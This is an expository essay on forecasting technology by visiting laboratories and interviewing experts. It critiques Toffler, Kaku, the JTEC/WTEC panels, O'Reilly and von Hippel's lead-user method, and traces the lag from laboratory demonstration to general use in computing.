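# Forecasting by visiting research laboratories and interviewing leading practitioners

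## What the method is and the argument behind it

Expert scanning is the practice of forecasting technology by visiting laboratories and interviewing people at the front of a field. The forecaster looks at what already works, asks the engineers and scientists building it what they expect to come of it, and uses their answers to describe the world some decades ahead. Expert scanning is one method of technology forecasting. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, includes in technology forecasting the invention, timing and performance of any useful machine, material or process, and the rate of its diffusion, or spread, through firms, households and institutions.

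"Expert scanning" is a descriptive label for a practice that has had several other names. Porter (2010), in *Technology foresight*, sorted about 48 methods into 13 families, though he called the sorting debatable. Touring laboratories would fit at least two of them: "monitoring and intelligence", alongside technology watch, and "expert opinion", alongside surveys and focus groups. The National Research Council uses "genius forecast" for a forecast by a single expert who relies on his own intuition. Touring laboratories comes close to that, except that the forecaster consults many other people's intuitions before using his own.

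### Two authors on their own practice

Two popular writers described this way of working in some detail. One was Alvin Toffler, whose *Future Shock* (1970) is about the distress people suffer when too much changes around them too quickly. He coined the title phrase in a 1965 magazine article, then spent five years visiting scores of universities, research centres, laboratories and government agencies and interviewing hundreds of people. His informants (the researchers, engineers or advanced users whom such a forecaster questions) included Nobel prizewinners, psychiatrists, businessmen, professional futurists and hippies. This mixture suited his subject, since he cared at least as much about how people cope with new technology as about the technology itself.

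Toffler asked readers to put "probably" or "in my opinion" in front of every "will", and to treat his dates with caution. Where hard data were lacking, he claimed a right and a duty to use anecdotes and the opinions of well-informed people. He cared more about being imaginative than about being entirely right, and compared himself to medieval mapmakers, whose maps were full of errors but still helped explorers find the New World. This is a reasonable defence of a book meant to stimulate thought, but a reader who accepts it has hardly any way to show that Toffler was wrong.

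Michio Kaku (1999) claimed much more in *Visions*, first published in 1997. Kaku, a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York, spent ten years interviewing more than 150 scientists, partly while preparing a weekly radio programme, and they let him into their offices and laboratories. He gave two reasons for trusting the result. The first was that he was reporting a rough agreement among the people who make the technology, whereas other futurists had offered their private opinions. The second, which he called the central reason for his greater accuracy, was that scientists now know the basic laws of matter, life and computation, and can therefore predict the general path of progress.

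Both reasons are weaker than they look. Kaku chose the informants and decided what they agreed on, so nobody else can easily check the consensus. He himself tells the cautionary story of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Kaku blames Leahy for ignoring the physicists who were working on the bomb, which is fair, but a visitor in 1945 would already have had to know which experts to believe. The laws of nature rule out some machines, but a forecaster can't tell from them which of the permitted machines a company will build, in what year, or at what price.

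For a later book, *Physics of the Future* (2011), Kaku interviewed more than 300 people and added the rule that every technology in the book must already exist as a prototype. The rule appears in the book's opening pages, which the public broadcaster VPM reprinted as *Excerpt* (2011). Kaku supports it with the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. He also presents Jules Verne as a forerunner who, in his view, foresaw so much because he kept questioning scientists about their work. The example is weak evidence, because Kaku picked Verne for his successes, and many other people who talked to scientists in the 1860s left no notable predictions.

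Air University's *Physics of the Future*, a review of the book for a US Air Force readership, credits Kaku with being an insider in science. An insider, in the stricter sense that matters here, works inside the organisation or field in question and makes forecasts of his own. Kaku is one in theoretical physics. In a gene therapy or robotics laboratory he is a well-educated visitor. (Neither author has scored well with the programmer Dan Luu, who graded old forecasts by well-known futurists and found most of Toffler's too vague to grade and very few of Kaku's correct.)

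### The four premises

Neither author set his reasoning out as a formal argument. Both needed the same four premises all the same:

1. What will be common later already exists somewhere in working form.
2. A visitor can gain access to it and understand it.
3. Informants report accurately on its state and its prospects.
4. The visitor can infer its spread and its effects from what he has seen.

Each of them can fail while the others hold, and the damage to the forecast differs from case to case.

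The method misses any future technology that does not yet exist anywhere. Kaku expected this, and wrote that he would almost inevitably overlook some important discoveries. Longer forecasts miss more, since laboratories in any given year contain more of what people will use in ten years than of what they will use in a hundred. Even if everything common in 2050 has a prototype today, it does not follow that today's prototypes will be common in 2050. The forecaster still has to choose among them, and that is most of the work of forecasting.

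The rule about prototypes can also make a forecast too timid. Neil Gershenfeld (2011) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewing Kaku's *Physics of the Future* in *Physics Today*, noted that the book promised real-time speech translation when an app for it was already available. He called the result a "future by committee" and thought that a stack of popular science covers would have yielded much the same forecast with less effort.

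Parag Khanna, in *The Annotated Toffler*, relates that IBM, Xerox and AT&T showed Alvin Toffler and his wife and collaborator Heidi technologies that the public had not yet seen, in return for the couple's analysis. The method is most valuable when it gives this kind of access, because newspaper readers could not have learned the same things. But the hosts decide what the visitor sees, and when access is patchy, the forecast misses work in areas where the visitor lacks contacts. Gershenfeld found several such gaps in Kaku's book. It introduced printed organic light-emitting displays as the basis of electronic paper and left out the electronic inks that e-book readers already used widely. It also described the goal of creating life without mentioning that researchers had already synthesised a self-replicating bacterial cell.

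Visitors gain little from seeing technology they don't understand, and even a professional can make mistakes. In Kaku's scenario for 2100, a traveller rarely refuels his magnetically levitating car because almost no friction slows it down. Gershenfeld pointed out that the car would still have to push through the air. A visitor who makes such mistakes can't tell a machine that nearly works from one that only looks impressive.

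The method also depends on the honesty and judgement of the informants. In criticising it, Gershenfeld complained that Kaku had questioned "technical evangelists" and passed on "aspirational technologies", which rested on their promoters' descriptions and not on the physics. His example was a contact lens that displays the internet, which the book praised without discussing how an eye could focus on a light source sitting directly on it. In such cases the predicted date is the first thing to go wrong, because the forecaster treats a device with an unsolved problem as one that only needs a manufacturer. The National Research Council, writing about expert opinion in general, advises forecasters to check experts for relevant knowledge, bias and balance across disciplines, and adds that some of the best experts are not well publicised. Interviewing more people helps only to a point, because if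 150 informants share a hope, asking all of them makes the forecaster more confident but no more accurate.

A laboratory visit gives the least support to the inference from a working device to its spread and effects. Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, asked members of the public about speech recognition, which by then they could use. Most users still preferred typing to talking, and they cited accuracy, privacy and online access as the main obstacles. A visitor to a speech laboratory could have judged accuracy but would have learned little about whether people mind being overheard. When this inference fails, the forecast still names the right device but gets wrong the lag between a working laboratory demonstration and general use, the number of users and the consequences for everyone else.

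In practice forecasters fill this gap by extrapolating from past trends, which they don't learn from what they see in laboratories. Kaku expected microprocessors to cost a cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020, based on the historical curve of chip costs. He used these prices to predict smart homes, smart clothes and smart jewellery. Khanna likewise describes the Tofflers' routine as listening, observing and extrapolating. Extrapolation is a separate method with its own sources of error.

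The argument needs all four premises, so it can fail even if each one is probably true. As an illustration, if each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The premises are not really independent, however. A company that controls what a visitor sees also chooses who talks to him, so access and accurate testimony will tend to fail together.

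### One question, several methods

Expert scanning is easy to confuse with other methods that draw on experts or on the state of the art. To see the differences, consider how each method would forecast when speech recognition will be in general use.

After his interviews, Kaku predicted in *Visions* that by 2020 people would speak to their appliances and the appliances would speak back. A journalist can use the same method on a smaller scale. *21st-Century Kitchen*, a 1997 article in the Christian Science Monitor, started from that year's new dictation products, which no longer required a pause between words. It forecast that within a few years, perhaps by 2002, consumers would begin to install kitchens that understand whole sentences.

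With a questionnaire, a researcher can put identically worded questions to many experts at once. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) describes one example. In 1997 Moore asked attendees of a specialist workshop on speech recognition to put a date to each of twelve possible future events, and six years later he repeated the survey with eight more. The result is a spread of dates. The researcher cannot pick the most quotable reply, and repeating the survey shows whether the expected dates are moving. But the researcher does not see any machines and cannot ask follow-up questions. The choice of respondents also matters. Ordinary people who later answered a modified version of the survey, run by Moore and two colleagues, were more optimistic than the experts.

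A Delphi survey is a questionnaire in several rounds. The RAND Corporation, a research institute founded to advise the US Air Force, developed it to stop dominant personalities and groupthink from spoiling expert panels. For the speech question, each panellist would give a date and a reason, the organisers would return an anonymous summary, and the panellists could then revise their dates. The survey ends when the answers settle or after a preset number of rounds, and the median is the forecast. The National Research Council notes that the push for consensus may suppress valuable minority views. Expert scanning has no such procedure, so the forecaster combines the answers in his own head.

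In document scanning, the forecaster reads documents instead of visiting laboratories. John Naisbitt based *Megatrends* on an analysis of more than two million articles in local American newspapers over twelve years. He reasoned that newspapers have a fixed amount of space for news, so a subject that gains space must be pushing another out. Applied to speech recognition, the method would show when newspapers began to give the subject space, which would date the public's interest. A forecaster would still have to guess how that interest relates to use.

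Trend extrapolation requires only a series of measurements, with no informants. For example, a forecaster could plot the error rate of speech recognisers year by year and extend the curve to estimate when the rate will fall below a level that users tolerate. This requires consistent progress, which Kenneth Church (2003), in *Speech and language processing*, observed that speech research could show over decades. He also warned of major dislocations that overturn the assumptions behind such a curve.

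Insiders make forecasts from their own work. Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, wrote in 1995, in a passage that Elon University reproduces, that within ten years computers would be able to decipher an arbitrary spoken sentence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and expected to have one by 1985. He later predicted that in 2009 people would create most text by speech. Luu judged that even in about 2013 automatic dictation was usable only with major corrections. An insider has access, at least in his own firm, but lacks a visitor's distance from the project. Kurzweil also had a business stake in the technology he was forecasting.

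### What makes a forecast possible to score

The answers above cannot be ranked because they concern different events. Gates wrote about what would be possible, the Monitor about when the first buyers would appear, and Kurzweil about how people would produce most of their text. "General use" could mean any of these. A forecast is scorable if people who disagree about the subject would agree, after the date has passed, on whether it came true. It needs a precise event, a deadline and a source for deciding the outcome. A scorable version of the speech forecast might be that, by the end of 2005, at least half of American adults will dictate text to a machine every week, according to a named national survey.

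Loosely worded predictions are hard to prove wrong. Luu left out all of Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make them false. Even firm statements are open to dispute. Luu marked Kaku's prediction of talking appliances as wrong because the book implied that they would be everywhere, though he granted that the direction was pretty good. He marked Kurzweil's prediction that people would be able to give their computers spoken commands in 2009 as right on a literal reading, though he thought it wrong in spirit.

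A scorable forecast is more informative with a probability attached, but Toffler offers only a blanket "probably". Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

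Calibration alone is easy to achieve and may be of little use. Suppose that one in ten of the technologies demonstrated in some field has reached general use within fifteen years. A forecaster could assign this base rate of 10% to every new demonstration without visiting any laboratories. He would be well calibrated if the past is a guide, but he could not say which technologies will succeed. A forecaster who visits laboratories hopes to tell the promising ones from the rest.

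How much a visit improves a forecast depends on how often the visitor is also impressed by demonstrations that later fail. Suppose he sees a hundred demonstrations at the same base rate, so that ten will succeed and ninety will fail. If he is impressed by nine of the successes and half of the failures, he is impressed 54 times and right in 9 of them. Being impressed should therefore raise his estimate from 10% to about 17%, which is a real gain, but he will probably feel far more confident than that. To calculate the figure, he would have to keep count of the impressive demonstrations that came to nothing.

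## How scans are carried out: one author, a visiting panel, or close watch on advanced users

In the simplest form of expert scanning, a single author tours laboratories, as Toffler and Kaku did. Such authors have no sampling plan, no second observer to catch a misunderstanding and no duty to show their draft to the people they visited.

### The visiting panel

A US government programme added some of these safeguards. From 1984 the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC) sent panels of American specialists to Japanese laboratories and later, renamed WTEC, to other countries too. Its founder, George Gamota, was a physicist who had overseen research for the Department of Defense. In *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context*, he recalls that when a president came home with an agreement to cooperate on technology, the White House science office would ask every agency what it knew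 about the country, and some officials answered from memory. Gamota wanted firsthand knowledge instead. His account of the procedure is detailed but not neutral, since he calls JTEC one of the best programmes around.

Staff at Loyola College in Baltimore helped select topics, recruited the panellists and arranged the visits. WTEC (2011) says its panels had about six technical experts, all leading authorities who were still technically active and knew both American and foreign research. Gamota adds that a panel had a chairman with a broad knowledge of the subject and at least one member who spoke Japanese. Companies including IBM, Apple and Bell Labs lent some of their top people.

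Requiring panellists to be active specialists addresses a weakness of the lone author, who may not understand what he sees. An engineer who struggles with the same problem at home will know which questions a demonstrator would find hard to answer. But he also has a stake in the findings. According to a grant summary on Grantome (1989), a website that lists research grants, the assessments were to help guide the management of American research in fields where "focussed funding" could speed up progress. A panellist who found Japan ahead was therefore making a case for spending on his own field. This does not show that any panel exaggerated, but it is a reason to want outside checks.

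As well as visiting laboratories, panellists read the literature and could send questions ahead. When a WTEC panel visited Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory in the 1990s, its host, a division director, answered its advance questions, according to the site report. He said his researchers were trying to build a single-electron device that would work at room temperature but had not yet succeeded. The laboratory was by then seven years and about $40 million into a ten-year project on quantum devices. An answer like this is more useful to a forecaster than a polished demonstration, because it shows how much work remains.

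Gamota had expected secrecy and found very little. Hosts rarely refused a JTEC team access, and the hardest visits to arrange were to the Japanese subsidiaries of American companies. William Holton, who chaired the panel on computer-integrated manufacturing of semiconductors, told him that some Japanese industrial laboratories were more forthcoming than the American companies he worked for. Several times, hosts wrote after a visit to ask the panel to leave certain proprietary technology out of its report. The reports therefore omitted some of what the visitors had learned, presumably about the work with the most commercial value.

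Each panellist probably spent four to six weeks on the job and wrote a chapter under his own name. Gamota contrasts this with panels that meet in Washington for a day or two and leave a staff member to write up the discussion. He considers that arrangement potentially dangerous when the members lack firsthand knowledge. Signing a chapter also puts the specialist's reputation at risk among colleagues who know the field.

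The chairman then drew up a chart showing Japan's present capability in each branch of the technology and how fast that capability was changing. Some critics called such charts simplistic. Gamota conceded that people could misread or misuse them, but he thought the benefits far greater. The charts required specialists to summarise their findings in a form that lay readers could follow, and he expected that nobody in a "headline-driven society" would heed their advice without such a summary.

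This is a good answer to a complaint about presentation, but it doesn't address forecasters' complaint that the judgments can't be scored. For example, Gamota's own summary of the studies lists Japanese work on biopolymers as weak "but gaining", with no date by which Japan would catch up and no test of whether it had.

Japanese experts reviewed the drafts before publication. If author and reviewer could not agree, the author's statement stayed and the reviewer's comment went into a footnote. Gamota denied that this compromised the assessments, and argued that both sides took more care because each knew the other would scrutinise their work. He is probably right about factual errors, and the footnote rule is sensible because it shows readers where the dispute lies without giving the host a veto. But reviewers can only correct what is in the draft, and they have no reason to mention a project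 that the panel never heard about.

JTEC also told panellists to stay within their expertise and avoid wider political and economic questions, because they might lack experience of them or have strong biases. It left recommendations to policymakers. These limits keep engineers from forecasting how a technology will spread and what effects it will have, which they can learn little about from a laboratory visit.

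The rule was hard to keep because the sponsors wanted to know about those effects. The Japanese Technology Evaluation Center's *JTEC/WTEC program summary, December 1992* (1992) lists drawing conclusions about US economic competitiveness over the next ten to fifteen years as part of the programme's purpose. Gamota himself reports a common belief in the studies that Japan would dominate more and more high-technology markets if current trends continued. That is an economic forecast by extrapolation, and the visits provided evidence both for and against it. Over the seven years that JTEC teams had followed Japanese software, large investments, including "software factories", had failed to close the gap with the United States.

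Gamota, the programme's founder, describes two panellists who were reluctant to join because they felt they already knew what was going on in Japan. One was a respected expert from a prestigious university, and the other was a senior technical manager from a leading industrial laboratory. Both changed their attitudes completely after the trip, and the manager, who had been to Japan once before, began to go at least twice a year. Because Gamota chose these two cases, they cannot show how often this happened, but they do show that a few weeks of visits changed views that two well-placed people had formed from reading and reputation.

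For GAO's *Foreign Technology* (1992), auditors working for Congress interviewed people who had compiled the government's lists of critical technologies. Several officials and company representatives called overseas visits by researchers one of the most effective ways to learn about the latest developments abroad. They found the information in federal clearinghouses often out of date or too general. Some also wanted researchers to prepare more thoroughly before they travelled. The interviewees were discussing how well visitors learn the present state of a field, and none reported on the accuracy of forecasts.

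The natural way to check a forecast is to visit again some years later. JTEC panels studied advanced computing in 1987 and again in 1990, when they could look back on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Gamota says that such pairs of studies show which predictions came true, which failed and what the panels missed, but he gives no count. Most subjects had no second visit because the programme depended on sponsors who were often unwilling to pay for one. Gamota lists this among JTEC's weaknesses and calls each report a snapshot.

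### Watching the alpha geeks

A forecaster can also watch the most advanced users instead of visiting laboratories. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books, did this as part of his business. *Inventing the Future* (O'Reilly, 2002) calls these users "alpha geeks", meaning hackers who build their own tools when existing products don't give them what they need. He thought they were often a few years ahead of their time. His company published what these users had learned and organised conferences where they could meet.

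O'Reilly's most carefully argued forecast was about web services, which let one program request data directly from another over the internet. In 2002 few websites offered this, so hackers wrote "spiders", programs that download web pages automatically and pick out the useful parts. One developer had built a carpool planner that took addresses from his company's employee database and used the MapQuest website to find colleagues who lived along the same route. O'Reilly's firm ran a spider that collected data on thousands of computer books from Amazon every three hours. In a typical run it downloaded about 24 million bytes, of which it needed fewer than 10,000.

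O'Reilly inferred from this waste that the owners of large sites would do better to supply their data efficiently and on their own terms, since outsiders were already taking it. He expected three stages. First, pioneers would scrape pages without permission. Then the sites would offer proper interfaces for programmers. Finally, one vendor, or a few competing ones, would combine these services into a kind of operating system for the internet, with applications that non-technical people would use every day.

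The inference is better than most that start from a laboratory prototype. Like a prototype, the thousands of unauthorised spiders showed that something could work, but they also showed that people wanted the result enough to put up with a clumsy way of getting it.

O'Reilly's second stage arrived quickly, at least at one company. *The O'Reilly Radar*, a set of notes on a presentation he gave in April 2003, describes Amazon Web Services as an existing product and gives it as his example of a wider trend towards databases that outsiders can reuse. He deserves only partial credit for forecasting this, since he had written a year earlier that the second stage was "starting to happen now". He gave no date for the third stage. Today's cloud and mapping services match some of it, but whether the stage has arrived depends on how comprehensive a platform must be to count.

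The essay covered more than web services. Arthur (2002), in *If you want something done, do it yourself*, reported in The Independent that O'Reilly had picked seven technologies, and gave them "a couple of years" to become part of the fabric of the online world. One was wireless networking. O'Reilly observed that the alpha geeks already connected wirelessly to all sorts of devices, through Bluetooth and an early version of Wi-Fi. He was right about the direction, since phones and laptops now routinely come with both. His timing is impossible to judge, because the deadline is in Arthur's words and neither man said how many people would have to be connected.

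Another of the seven was grid computing, in which many ordinary PCs lend their idle time to a large calculation. O'Reilly's evidence was SETI@home, a screensaver that searched radio signals for signs of alien life and had 3.7 million users. He expected a computing utility much like the power grid. The advanced users had revealed a real demand, and companies do now buy computing power much as they buy electricity. But that power comes mainly from large data centres and hardly at all from other people's idle PCs, the source the advanced users had suggested.

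This is a respectable record, but it comes from a short list that O'Reilly chose himself, with no count of the hackers' enthusiasms that came to nothing. The 2003 notes list the nine filters he used to select subjects. Some of them, such as accelerating uptake, grassroots support and a place on a long-term trend, are plausible signs that a technology will spread. Others, such as a real need for information and the existence of professional practitioners, seem better suited to choosing subjects for computer books. O'Reilly also promoted the technologies he picked, which may have helped a little to make his forecasts come true.

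### The lead-user method

Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already made watching users a formal procedure. *Lead Users* (von Hippel, 1986) starts from a problem in market research. Companies ask typical customers what they want, but when a product is very new or its field changes fast, those customers have no experience to base an answer on. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) supports this with psychological experiments in which people who had recently used an object in the familiar way found it harder to use it in a new way.

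Von Hippel proposed asking lead users instead. Lead users have a need months or years before it becomes general in the market, so they can describe it from experience. Because they would also benefit greatly from a solution, they may already have built one. In earlier studies, von Hippel had found that users developed 82% of the commercialised scientific instruments in his sample, and 63% of the innovations in equipment for making semiconductors and electronic subassemblies.

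Urban and von Hippel tried the four-step method on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in electronic products (*Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, 1988).

The first step is to identify an important trend and choose measures of how far along it a user is and how much the user would gain from progress. The researchers telephoned managers at several firms and asked who their most expert engineer was. After talking to these engineers, they chose the density of components on a board, which had risen for years and made products cheaper, smaller and faster. They measured a firm's position by the number of layers in its boards, the width of the printed lines and the use of components soldered directly to the surface. They judged expected benefit by the firm's dissatisfaction with commercial software, its early adoption,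 its self-reported reputation for innovation, and whether it had built its own system.

In the second step, the researcher screens the market to find the lead users. Urban and von Hippel contacted about 178 qualified people in 1985, and 136 completed the questionnaire. A cluster analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar answers, put 38 of them into a lead-user group. These firms designed boards with 7.1 layers on average, against 4.0 for the rest, and had first used design software about seven years earlier. The widest difference was that 87% of the lead users had built their own systems, compared with 1% of the others. Suppliers had told the researchers that few of their customers would have such systems because of the cost and expertise involved, but 23% of all the responding firms had built one, and one firm had put more than 25 person-years into it.

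The third step is to develop a product idea with some of the lead users. Experts from five firms near MIT, four of which had built their own systems, specified the best design software that existing technology allowed. They could include only features that at least one of them had already put into practice. This is stricter than Kaku's rule about prototypes, because each feature had to work in somebody's daily business. Nobody yet knew whether all the features would work together, or at what cost.

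In the final step, ordinary users judge the result, because lead users may want things that nobody else will. Respondents compared the new concept with their present system, the best commercial system, and a system for laying out curved boards that one lead user had designed for its own products. The researchers included this last system to detect respondents who favor anything new.

| System | First choice of respondents | Average stated probability of purchase at $150,000 |
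|---|---|---|
| Lead users' concept | 78.6% | 51.7% |
| Respondent's present system | 9.8% | not asked |
| System for curved boards | 6.5% | 26.0% |
| Best commercial system | 4.9% | 20.0% |

Even at $200,000, the stated probability of buying the lead users' system was 37.7%. Ordinary users liked it nearly as much as lead users did, with 80.5% ranking it first compared with 92.3% of lead users. Both percentages are higher than the 78.6% for the whole sample, so some respondents must be missing from this comparison. The two groups were also small to begin with, at 17 lead users and 43 others.

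The result is encouraging but far from a successful forecast. Respondents only read one-page descriptions, and nobody built or sold the product. A description of an ideal system also has an advantage over a real one whose faults people know. Urban and von Hippel also point out that they did not test a concept from a group of ordinary users, so the study cannot show that lead users were the reason for the enthusiasm. A group of average engineers with the same freedom might also have produced a popular concept.

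A later study at the manufacturer 3M, by Lilien, Morrison, Searls, Sonnack and von Hippel (2002), did compare product ideas from lead-user projects with ideas from conventional projects that 3M ran at the same time. They put the projected annual sales of the average lead-user project at $146 million after five years, more than eight times the forecast for the average conventional one. The study therefore judged the method by forecast sales rather than actual sales. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, criticised the study for relying on subjective and personal measures of performance, and remarked that many researchers had cited its conclusion but none seemed to have reviewed it thoroughly. Von Hippel co-authored both tests of his own method, which makes the shortage of independent checks more serious.

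### Cost, horizon and blind spots

A lone author needs little money but, like Toffler and Kaku, may spend years on the visits. A panel of six specialists, each working four to six weeks, takes 24 to 36 weeks of expensive working time, not counting staff and travel. The 1989 grant provided $538,000 for five JTEC panels, or about $108,000 each, but several agencies supported the work, so the full cost may have been higher. Fifteen years later the National Science Foundation (2004) awarded WTEC $5,276,409 for at least nine study tours and three workshops. That is at most about $586,000 per tour, which few private forecasters could pay.

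Watching advanced users can be much cheaper, particularly if the forecaster finds them by asking around. *Searching for Lead User Innovations*, a chapter in von Hippel's later book *Democratizing Innovation*, recommends "pyramiding", in which the researcher asks people with a strong interest in a subject to name someone more expert than themselves, then asks that person the same question. In experiments, this often found good informants much more efficiently than mass screening. However, the forecaster reaches only people whom others in the network know and respect.

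The three forms also differ in how far ahead they forecast. Kaku wrote about the year 2100. JTEC's stated horizon was ten to fifteen years, O'Reilly's hackers were a few years ahead, and von Hippel's lead users are ahead by months or years. Much of the difference comes from the kind of evidence used, because lead users can only report needs they already have, while a laboratory may contain something that won't leave it for decades. Unfortunately, the author working alone makes the longest forecasts and has the fewest checks.

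A lone author tends to miss fields in which he has no contacts, while a panel misses whatever its sponsors don't ask about. JTEC, for example, carried out no studies of pharmaceutical, medical or environmental technologies in its first eight years. Panels can also pass their impressions on to later panels. The first JTEC teams were so disappointed by research at Japanese universities that for a long while few later teams wanted to visit one, except to pay a social call. University research then improved, and recent teams had noticed this by the time Gamota wrote, but with so few research visits the programme was badly placed to see the improvement as it happened.

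Those who watch advanced users can easily mistake an unusual need for an early one. Ordinary users who reject a lead user's solution may not need it yet, or may never need it. Urban and von Hippel suggest looking at how the response varies with expertise. If people who know the subject better like the idea more, its appeal will probably grow, whereas a cool response from the most expert of the ordinary users suggests a niche. For example, a forecaster who had visited only the firm that designed the system for curved circuit boards would have found a demanding user at the front of the field with a solution to a real problem, but fewer than 7% of the respondents made that system their first choice.

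## How long laboratory work takes to reach general use

The first premise of expert scanning is that future technology already exists somewhere in working form. This holds up fairly well in computing, because the lag from demonstration to general use has often been twenty years or more. A forecaster who toured the right laboratories in 1975 could have seen much of the technology found in offices in 1995. He would also have seen machines that were never used outside the laboratory, and he could hardly have told from the demonstrations that the successful ones would take until 1995, rather than 1980, to reach general use.

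### Mice, windows and networks

The computer mouse is the standard example of slow movement from laboratory to general use. *The Long Nose of Innovation* (Buxton, 2008) dates the first mouse to about 1965, when William English and Doug Engelbart built it. Researchers at a Canadian government laboratory had copied it by 1968. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) adopted a version around 1973 for the Alto, its experimental personal computer. In 1980 a Pittsburgh firm released what Buxton believes was the first computer sold with a mouse. Apple's Macintosh brought the device to public attention in 1984, but Buxton calls it ubiquitous only from the release of Microsoft's Windows 95, thirty years after the first demonstration.

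Buxton, who worked at Microsoft, coined the term "long nose" for the years engineers spend refining an idea in near obscurity before it suddenly gets wide attention. He concludes that any technology that will have a significant impact in the next ten years must already be at least ten years old. If he is right, a forecaster with a ten-year horizon can ignore new inventions and look for neglected old ones.

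The graphical interface took about as long. *A Brief History of Human Computer Interaction Technology* (Myers, 1996) starts with Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's 1963 doctoral project at MIT, which let people grab, move and resize objects on a screen with a light pen. Engelbart's group demonstrated side-by-side windows in 1968, and overlapping windows first appeared at PARC in 1974. Xerox began selling the Star, a computer with a graphical interface, in 1981. If Windows 95 again marks general use, the lag was 32 years from Sketchpad and 21 from the first overlapping windows.

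In networking, Myers dates the ARPAnet, a US research network, to 1969, when it became operational, and PARC's Ethernet, which links computers within a building, to 1973. The World Wide Web followed in 1990. By 2012, when the National Research Council published *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology*, one third of the world's population was online, more than forty years after the ARPAnet began. The lag would be much shorter if general use meant use in American offices.

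The measured lag also depends on how broadly a historian defines the technology. Hypertext, in which documents link to one another, was working in Engelbart's laboratory in 1965. The web is an application of hypertext, and by 1996 Myers was describing its "spectacular growth". The lag was therefore about thirty years for hypertext but about six for the web. Counterexamples to Buxton's rule are hard to find, partly because almost every invention draws on an older one and he claims only that the basic concept will be ten years old.

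The spreadsheet fits the rule less well. According to Myers, the first was VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston developed for the Apple II home computer in 1977 and 1978, while they were students. They drew on an algorithm from an MIT laboratory, but Myers lists no earlier spreadsheet. By the mid-1980s businesses used spreadsheets widely. A forecaster who visited laboratories in 1975 and looked ten years ahead would have missed one of the main reasons offices bought personal computers.

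### From first research to a billion dollars

The National Research Council has tried to go beyond single cases with a chart, first published in 1995 and updated several times since. The chart, known as "tire tracks" for its parallel lines, shows when universities and industrial laboratories worked on each field, when the first product appeared and when annual sales passed a billion dollars.

The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) puts the usual interval between initial research on a major new idea and commercial success at no less than ten years, and more often fifteen. It also says that every case on its chart took "decades" to go from first concept to successful market. Its examples fit the longer estimate better. Work on speech recognition began in earnest in the early 1970s and produced a successful program for continuous speech on personal computers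 in 1997. Researchers developed the basic methods for shading three-dimensional images in the 1960s, and consumer products first used them in the 1990s.

Buxton's estimate is longer still. He says twenty years is typical and thirty is not unusual. He took this from a history that his colleague Butler Lampson presented in 2003 to the Council's computing board. The same board produces the chart, so his estimate and the chart's are probably not independent.

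A billion dollars a year is a low threshold for general use. Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, concluded from a later version of the chart that personal computers had passed it by the mid-1980s, about a decade before Buxton would call the mouse ubiquitous. The 1997 speech product was a success by the Council's standard, but Luu was still dissatisfied with dictation about sixteen years later. The lag to general use is therefore probably longer than the chart suggests.

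Patents provide a larger sample. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that research papers on human-computer interaction were on average 10.5 years old when patents cited them, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. The median age rose from around five years in 1989 to between ten and fifteen in 2014. Some of that rise may be because the field was young in 1989 and had few old papers to cite. Even so, ten years is a long time for an early step toward general use, since many patented ideas never become products and the others still have to find users.

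The wide variation in how long research takes to reach general use is a bigger problem for a forecaster than the long average. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), which updates the chart, concludes that the time to commercial impact varies widely and that it is hard to predict which research will have an impact quickly. Some ideas also go out of fashion and come back. Companies worked on virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one computer. Academics reinvented them in the 1990s to run several software environments on one chip, and cloud computing now depends on them. Neural networks had a similar revival. A forecaster who visited laboratories while these ideas were out of fashion would have found few people working on either, and the people he interviewed might well have advised him to leave them out of the book.

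### What Apple's visitors saw at PARC

Apple staff visited PARC twice in 1979, and the second visit has become a founding legend of the personal computer. In *Inside the 1979 Silicon Valley demo that made Apple what it is*, the journalist Michael Hiltzik warns that accounts of it are unusually contradictory. When he researched his history of PARC, some of the lab's scientists no longer knew whether they had attended or had only heard about it.

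Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs said he offered Xerox 100,000 Apple shares at $10.50 each in return for access to PARC's technology. The first demonstration mostly covered work PARC had already made public, including the Alto, its mouse and a word processor. Jef Raskin, an Apple engineer with friends at PARC, then told Jobs that the researchers had held back most of their best work. Jobs complained to Xerox headquarters, which ordered PARC to let the group back in. Stanford's *The Xerox PARC Visit* places Jobs only at the second demonstration, so he may have known about the first from his staff's reports. A forecaster without a contact like Raskin would have mistaken the first demonstration for the state of the art.

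The second was the full version that PARC normally gave to potential corporate customers. In *Excerpts from an Oral History Interview with Steve Jobs*, recorded in 1995, Jobs recalled that PARC had shown him the graphical interface, a network of about 200 Altos with email, and object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from self-contained parts that they can change separately. All three later became common, but the graphical interface impressed Jobs so much that he did not take in the other two, and he said he needed years to rediscover them.

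According to Hiltzik, Jobs watched text move jerkily up the screen, line by line, and remarked that smooth movement would be nicer. Dan Ingalls, a PARC researcher, made a small change to the code, and the text immediately scrolled smoothly. Hiltzik writes that a programmer might have needed hours to do this on any other system. If this account is right, Jobs had seen object-oriented programming at work, but he still came away thinking about the screen.

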